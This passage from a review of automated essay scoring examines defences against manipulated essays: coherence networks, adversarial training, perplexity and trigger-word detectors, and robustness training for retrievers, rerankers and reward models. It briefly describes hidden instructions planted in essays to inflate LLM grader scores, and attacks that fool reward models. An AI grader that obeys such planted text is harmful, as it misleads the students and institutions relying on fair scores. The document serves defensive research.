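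Spelling and a suitable level of formality accounted for 45% of that gap. Every reader gave every machine-written essay full marks for spelling. The student essays did better on original content and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed poorly on both. This is a case study, since it had only six student essays and the readers recorded a guess about each essay's source as they marked it. It does show how a scorer could closely match human totals and still give much of its credit for form. Changing how much credit form receives would require revising the rubric as well as the software.

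Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* that assessment has always relied on an unstated assumption that the quality of a text reflects its author's ability. If a student submits a chatbot's essay, even the most accurate score measures the chatbot's writing, so improving the scorer's accuracy can't make the score reflect the student's ability.

Hao expects the problem mainly in unsupervised assignments, since supervised exams can restrict access to AI tools. Where a test forbids AI use, Hao recommends screening essays for it before scoring. E-rater's features can help with this screening. Zhong and colleagues' classifiers used seven of them to separate a known model's essays from student essays with 95% to 99.5% accuracy. The model-written essays were unedited, and the researchers expect accuracy to fall when students revise the text or mix in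 their own writing.

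## Training and designing scorers to resist manipulated text

Besides screening essays before scoring, developers have tried to build scorers that resist manipulation, either by adding components that measure coherence or relevance or by training on manipulated essays. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2024 and concerns neural networks and BERT, so it is weak evidence about LLM graders.

### Scoring how neighbouring sentences connect

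Taghipour and Ng's LSTM network averages its internal states over the whole essay, so training does little to make it sensitive to sentence order. *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input* (Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe, 2018) pairs it with a second network that scores only how well neighbouring sentences fit together.

The second network passes the words of each sentence through an LSTM layer and keeps the layer's state at the last word, a list of 100 numbers, as a summary of the sentence. It then combines the summaries of every three neighbouring sentences and gives each group a score between 0 (shuffled) and 1 (in order). An essay with $N$ sentences has $N-2$ overlapping groups, and its coherence score is their average:

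$$\text{coherence} = \frac{1}{N-2}\sum_{j=1}^{N-2} y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is the score of group $j$. If an essay of six sentences has group scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, its coherence is about 0.68. An earlier model multiplied the group scores, which would give 0.06, so a single awkward transition could give a whole essay a very low coherence score.

To create incoherent essays, the team shuffled the sentences of 2,081 high-scoring ASAP essays, making ten versions of each. They then trained the two networks jointly, with a shared set of word representations. For an ordinary essay, both networks learned to predict the human score, on the assumption that better essays are usually more coherent. For a shuffled copy, the coherence network's target was zero, but the essay-scoring network's target was still the original's score.

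That last choice trains the main scorer to ignore shuffling, but setting the essay target to zero as well reduced agreement with human raters on ordinary essays (QWK) from 0.724 to 0.449. Farag and colleagues attribute this partly to a bias towards predicting zeros. The training data included four shuffled copies of each selected essay, so a network that barely responds to order would have received the same words once with a high score and four times with a zero.

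After training, the system subtracts the coherence score from the essay score. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system flags the essay and gives it a zero.

| System | QWK on ordinary essays | Original scored above its own shuffled copy | Original scored above any shuffled essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM network alone | 0.739 | 43% | 47% |
| Coherence network alone | – | 95% | 69% |
| Both, trained separately and then combined | 0.719 | 61% | 57% |
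| Both, trained jointly | 0.724 | 77% | 78% |

By itself, the coherence network nearly always ranked an essay above a shuffled version of the same essay, but it did much worse when the shuffled essay could come from another student. A live test is more like the second comparison, because the scorer never has an original to compare with.

The 43% for the LSTM network is hard to reconcile with Kabra and colleagues' results. Their version of the same network gave lower scores to 89% of essays after their grammar was broken, words were swapped for synonyms or sentences were shuffled. If the three tests were the same size, about two-thirds of the shuffled essays would have scored lower even if all the rises came from shuffling. This strengthens the suspicion that another step in their program, rather than the changes to the essays, lowered the network's scores.

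### What the coherence check misses

Joint training still leaves many shuffled essays undetected. The threshold is the average gap among shuffled essays in a development set, so if the gaps are spread evenly around that average, about half will fall below it and go undetected. The 77% in the table is consistent with this, because if the system ranked undetected copies no better than chance, it must have flagged about 54% of all shuffled copies (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.77).

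Shuffled essays of middling quality probably escape detection more often. Suppose shuffled copies of top essays average 0.85 for the essay and 0.15 for coherence, on a scale of 0 to 1. The threshold is the difference, 0.7, and a shuffled essay with an essay score of 0.5 can't reach it even if its coherence score is 0. Farag and colleagues tested only shuffled copies of high-scoring essays, so their results don't show how often middling ones escape. Honest students who organise their work badly are less likely to be flagged for the same reason, because their essay scores are usually low too.

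Checking coherence in groups of three sentences also misses most repetition. If a student pastes in a 20-sentence essay twice, only two of the 38 groups cross the join. A well-organised essay on the wrong subject would go undetected too, because its coherence would be normal throughout.

The system wrongly flagged 0.38% of ordinary essays on average. When the two networks did not share word representations, the rate was 1%, and the wrongly flagged essays tended to be long.

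### Three scores combined in two stages

*Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* adds a check for relevance. Three LSTM networks score meaning, coherence and relevance from BERT's representations of the sentences. The meaning network learns from human scores. The coherence network learns from the same scores and from shuffled essays with a target score of zero. The relevance network takes the question's sentences followed by the essay's, and its zero-scored examples are essays written for other ASAP questions.

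In the second stage, a gradient-boosted model combines the three scores with hand-picked features: the number of grammar errors, essay length, word and sentence length, the number of clauses and vocabulary size. The table gives the average QWK over the eight ASAP questions.

| Version | Ordinary essays only | Shuffled essays added | Off-topic essays added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning score alone | 0.730 | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.160 |
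| Hand-picked features alone | 0.718 | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.773 | 0.651 | 0.883 | 0.709 |

The researchers measured the 0.773 without the defence, removing the coherence and relevance scores because the data contained no manipulated essays. The paper therefore doesn't show how much the defence reduces accuracy on ordinary essays.

The other columns are also on a different footing from the first. When half the essays deserve a zero and the rest mostly score well above it, separating the two groups is enough to produce high agreement. To estimate how many manipulated essays got through, suppose that ordinary scores average 60% of the scale with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that QWK on ordinary essays is 0.77. If a share $m$ of the manipulated essays keep their original scores and the rest get zero, then

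$$\text{QWK} \approx 1 - \frac{0.0092 + 0.2m}{0.22 + 0.02m}$$

The numerator is the average squared error, and the denominator is the error expected by chance. Catching every manipulated essay would give 0.96, and catching none would give 0.13. The undefended versions got 0.12 and 0.13 with shuffled essays added, so they apparently gave shuffled essays much the same scores as the originals. On the same assumptions, the full system's 0.651 corresponds to missing about 35% of the shuffled essays, and its 0.883 corresponds to missing about 8% of the off-topic ones. The paper's plot of predicted scores is roughly consistent with these estimates, with more than 82% of manipulated essays in the bottom fifth of the scale.

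The relevance network also learned much faster, needing three passes through the training data compared with 120 for the coherence network. The paper attributes the difference to the many possible ways to shuffle an essay. The relevance task may also have been too easy, because all the off-topic essays answered one of seven other questions. A network could learn to recognise those seven subjects without learning what makes an essay relevant to its own question.

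### Adding altered essays to the training data

Adversarial training adds no new parts to the scorer, but it requires target scores for the altered essays. Kabra and colleagues set these using their human survey. They chose five alterations for which human and machine scores differed most and trained on equal numbers of original and altered essays. The target for an altered essay was its original score minus the average human deduction for that alteration, such as 2 points for broken grammar.

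They then tested the retrained models on the same alteration and on different ones. They report that the measures improved only marginally, with the largest improvement on the alteration used in training. They also report that the share of altered essays with higher scores increased, which would be worse.

The fixed deduction may be part of the reason. Every essay with broken grammar lost 2 points, whether the change made a sentence clumsy or destroyed the main argument. On a question scored from 0 to 3, subtracting 2 would also give weak essays negative targets unless the team rescaled or limited the scores.

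Short-answer graders gained more than essay scorers from training on altered text, both in Ding and colleagues' study and in the medical exam. The altered answers could all be given a target score of zero, which is simpler than estimating how many points an altered essay should lose.

### Training on rewritten phrases

Philip and Tashu (2024), in *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring*, trained scorers to give an essay the same score when its wording changes. Their program selects an essay's most important sentences, finds the most distinctive word in each, and blanks out the phrase around it. A language model fills the gap with new words, and a filter keeps only replacements that are more typical of essays with the original's score than of essays with any other score.

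The researchers tested three kinds of scorer on four ASAP questions. The table gives the average QWK when the program replaced 30% of the words in each selected sentence and the researchers added one rewritten essay for every two originals. The GRU network is similar to an LSTM, and DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

| Scorer | Original essays | Rewritten essays added to the test | After training on rewritten essays too |
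|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM network | 0.745 | 0.628 | 0.795 |
| GRU network | 0.740 | 0.618 | 0.792 |
| DistilBERT | 0.731 | 0.630 | 0.788 |

Philip and Tashu give the average gains from training as 0.163, 0.167 and 0.148, slightly less than the differences in the table. The gains varied. When the program replaced 40% of the words, training raised the GRU network's QWK on question 5 only from 0.609 to 0.638, far below the 0.828 the network had reached on the original essays.

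On average, the scorers agreed with the human scores better on the mixed test after retraining than they had on the original essays before retraining. That is suspicious, because rewriting should make scoring harder. The filter may be responsible, because it chooses phrases typical of a particular score. Those phrases are clues to the correct score, and a scorer trained on the same program's output could learn to use them. The program also created more rewritten essays for rare scores, which changed the mix of scores in the test, and that alone can change QWK.

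No human rated the rewritten essays. Replacing the central phrase of an important sentence could easily change what the essay argues, in which case a different score would be correct. Training the scorer to ignore such changes could make it more overstable. Kabra and colleagues instead train scorers to give altered text lower scores. A scorer trained both ways would have to distinguish harmless rewording from changes that damage the essay, which many of the tested scorers seem unable to do.

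### Detecting unusual word contributions

Singla and colleagues built detectors to run alongside unmodified scorers. They wrote that adversarial training had proved ineffective, citing Ding and colleagues, although Ding and colleagues' classifier rejected most nonsense answers after adversarial training.

Trigger words make unusually large contributions to the score, and one detector uses this to look for universal triggers. It is a small LSTM network that receives only each word's contribution, calculated with integrated gradients, in the order the words appear.

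The team trained the detector on some triggers and tested it on others, using 600 essays per question, half of them with triggers. Its accuracy averaged 94.3% over the 24 combinations of scorer and question. For the BERT scorer on question 2, its accuracy was 90%, compared with 71% for a similar detector that used BERT's representations of the text instead of the contributions.

These figures look less impressive for an exam in which few students use triggers. On question 2, the detector caught 99% of the essays with triggers, and 84% of its flags were correct. With equal numbers of essays with and without triggers, that means it also flagged about 19% of honest essays. If 100 essays in 10,000 contained a trigger, it would catch 99 of them but also flag nearly 1,900 honest ones. On question 8, it flagged about 4% of honest essays.

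The unseen triggers also came from the same search program as those in the training set. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for words that raise the score without making unusually large contributions, but the team did not test this.

### Detecting improbable text

The other detector targets gibberish, shuffled text and misused synonyms. The researchers trained GPT-2 on genuine student essays and then calculated each new essay's perplexity. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to word $i$ and the essay has $n$ words,

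$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

If every word has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, then learns the normal range only from genuine essays. Singla and colleagues set it to treat 1% of the training essays as anomalies.

| Essays | Question 2 | Question 6 | Question 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
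| Genuine, correctly passed | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Shuffled, flagged | 100% | 98% | 98.9% |
| Synonyms, flagged | 82.5% | 80% | 83% |
| BABEL gibberish, flagged | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The shuffling result is ambiguous because the researchers shuffled both words and sentences earlier in the study, and the table doesn't specify which kind of shuffling it covers. Shuffled words are much easier to detect than shuffled sentences, because reordering sentences leaves each one fluent.

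The detector flagged fewer than 1% of genuine essays, but weak writers and people still learning English probably get more than their share of these false alarms, because heavy misspelling and broken grammar make text harder to predict. Singla and colleagues don't report the human scores of the wrongly flagged essays, which would have been a simple check.

In a pilot at a language testing company, three experts and 20 paid test-takers tried to fool the company's scorer. The detectors did well on gibberish, repetition, trigger words and invented words, with an average F1 score of 0.89. On bad grammar and partly copied questions, they caught 52% of attempts with an F1 of only 0.48, which implies that more than half of these flags were false alarms. The researchers point out that bad grammar can reflect either manipulation or limited English, and that repeating part of the question is an accepted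 way to begin an answer.

The method may miss a fluent essay on the wrong subject. GPT-2 may assign slightly lower probabilities to its vocabulary, but nothing in the method compares the essay with the question, and Singla and colleagues did not test off-topic essays. Averaging can also hide added passages. If a 400-word essay has a perplexity of 20 and a student adds 40 words of song lyrics with a perplexity of 60, the perplexity of the whole essay rises only to about 22. Essays by language models typically have lower perplexity than students' essays. An isolation forest can flag unusually low values as well as high ones, but the only machine-written essays Singla and colleagues tested were BABEL's.

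### Manipulations that were not in the training data

Developers can train a scorer only on tricks they know about, and students can invent new ones. The two-stage system's developers tested it on the same two manipulations they had used to train it. Kabra and colleagues tested a BERT scorer from the paper describing that system, and it gave gibberish very high marks, though they may not have run the full system. In the medical exam, training on two guessing strategies protected against a third in two of three cases. One detector for injected instructions caught familiar commands but missed nearly all the fabricated grading examples.

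Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied this transfer more systematically in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They tested retrievers, which find passages relevant to a search query; rerankers, which put those passages in order; and reward models, which score chatbot responses. They did not test essay scorers, but these models also take in text and output a number.

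Their training method avoids having to decide how many points an altered text should lose. For most alterations, it adds a penalty whenever the altered text $r'$ scores higher than the original $r$:

$$\text{penalty} = w \cdot \max\bigl(0,\ f(r') - f(r)\bigr)^2$$

Here $f$ is the model's score and $w$ sets the strength of the training. The penalty is zero if the score stays the same or falls. This is close to the weakest standard in essay testing, which requires only that damaging an essay lower its score, but it also allows the score to stay the same.

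The table compares two kinds of attack. In the first, a program makes small edits to letters and words until an irrelevant passage ranks first or a bad response outscores a good one. In the second, the program inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score rises. The combined training covers both attacks and two methods that use the model's gradients.

| Model | Trained against | Successful edit attacks | Successful insertions | Performance on ordinary tasks |
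|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Nothing | 99.7% | 31.2% | 57.0 |
| Retriever | Edits | 94.8% | 29.5% | 57.4 |
| Retriever | Insertions | 99.3% | 10.2% | 57.0 |
| Retriever | Combined | 93.5% | 10.4% | 57.7 |
| Reranker | Nothing | 94.2% | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Reranker | Edits | 75.6% | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| Reranker | Insertions | 96.2% | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| Reranker | Combined | 80.8% | 0.3% | 62.4 |
| Reward model | Nothing | 93.3% | 2.3% | 63.3 |
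| Reward model | Edits | 67.0% | 1.8% | 63.0 |
| Reward model | Insertions | 85.0% | 0.03% | 63.4 |
| Reward model | Combined | 62.7% | 0.03% | 62.9 |

Training the reranker against one kind of attack made the other slightly more successful, but training the reward model against insertions also gave some protection against edits. Combined training usually protected against the widest range of attacks, with little effect on ordinary performance. However, attacks that used plausible replacement words from another language model still succeeded more than 90% of the time on all three models, even after combined training.

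Tamber and colleagues also trained the models to give paraphrases similar scores, an approach similar to Philip and Tashu's. This training gave weak and inconsistent protection, so they left it out of the combined training. That is a reason to doubt that training on rewritten phrases would protect an essay scorer against pasted lyrics or repeated paragraphs.

The high success rates for edits would not carry over to an exam, where a student usually gets one attempt and no feedback. The attacking program could work for up to 512 rounds, trying 256 versions in each and keeping the best. The training worked well against inserted sentences, which are closer to what students do. It is unknown whether it would work equally well for essays, since relevance to a search query is a narrower quality than good writing, and an added sentence sometimes improves an essay.

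### Limiting how much a language model can affect the score

Another approach is to design the test so that even an unanticipated manipulation can do only limited damage. The Duolingo English Test does this by confining each language-model rating to one component of writing. Madnani and colleagues wrote in a 2026 report, quoted by Huang and colleagues, that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability". Duolingo describes a related approach to its speaking tasks, in which machine-learning models evaluate many separate features tied to dimensions such as content.

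Averaging a language model's score with other components limits how much manipulated text can change the final score. If a test averages four components, each scored from 1 to 6, and the model scores only one, a hidden instruction that raises that component from 2 to 6 adds one point to the final score. The same instruction could add four points if the model scored the whole essay. The limit applies to any manipulation, including those not yet discovered, as long as it doesn't affect the other components.

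Using several scoring components may not protect against manipulated text. Duolingo's test uses various language models and other machine-learning models across its components, and a single trick could affect several of them. In Karjus and colleagues' trial on Estonian essays, GPT-4.1 scored nine criteria separately, but one added instruction still raised every total. Separate components offer little protection if the same model scores all of them from the same text. Feature-based components also have weaknesses; e-rater, for example, has given generous scores to machine-written essays.

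In steering experiments on small base models, Huang and colleagues found no separate internal controls for the criteria. This is a reason to separate the criteria in the software around the model rather than rely on a single model to keep them apart.

Huang and colleagues give no figures for the accuracy of Duolingo's design or its resistance to manipulation. The closest test of a similar idea comes from Walsh and Ivan, whose hybrid scorer rewarded a stock phrase but not duplication.

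### Costs in accuracy and effort

The published costs to honest students are small where researchers measured them, but several studies did not.

| Defence | Cost on honest essays | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence network, trained jointly | QWK falls from 0.739 to 0.724; 0.38% of essays wrongly get zero | Generating shuffled essays, which is automatic |
| Two-stage system | Not reported for the defended version | Three networks, a grammar checker and a combining model |
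| Training on human deductions | Not reported | A survey of readers for every alteration |
| Training on rewritten phrases | Not reported separately from rewritten essays | Language models to rewrite and filter; no human scoring |
| Word-contribution detector | About 4% to 19% wrongly flagged on three questions | Access to the scorer's gradients; people to check flags |
| Perplexity detector | 0.4% to 0.9% wrongly flagged on three questions | One language model; people to check flags |
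| Separate components | Not reported | Experts to define and validate each component |

The coherence network lowered QWK, but not by a statistically significant amount. Some changes meant to make scorers less superficial have improved agreement, as Jeon and Strube's content information did for a network that rewarded longer essays.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Singla and colleagues calculated word contributions using 20 to 50 steps between the blank input and the essay, so checking an essay takes much more computation than scoring it. A school that uses a commercial LLM grader without access to its internals cannot use this method, but a perplexity detector needs only the text. Karjus and colleagues recommend choosing a mixture of language models and simpler statistical tools that balances accuracy, transparency, robustness and cost, but they did not test whether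 such a mixture is harder to manipulate.

The effect of a false alarm depends on how flagged essays are handled. Farag and colleagues' system gives every flagged essay a zero. At its measured error rate, it would fail about 380 honest students in 100,000. Singla and colleagues recommend sending flagged essays to human readers. The perplexity detector would raise up to 900 false alarms per 100,000 essays, which would take up to 75 hours to read at five minutes each.
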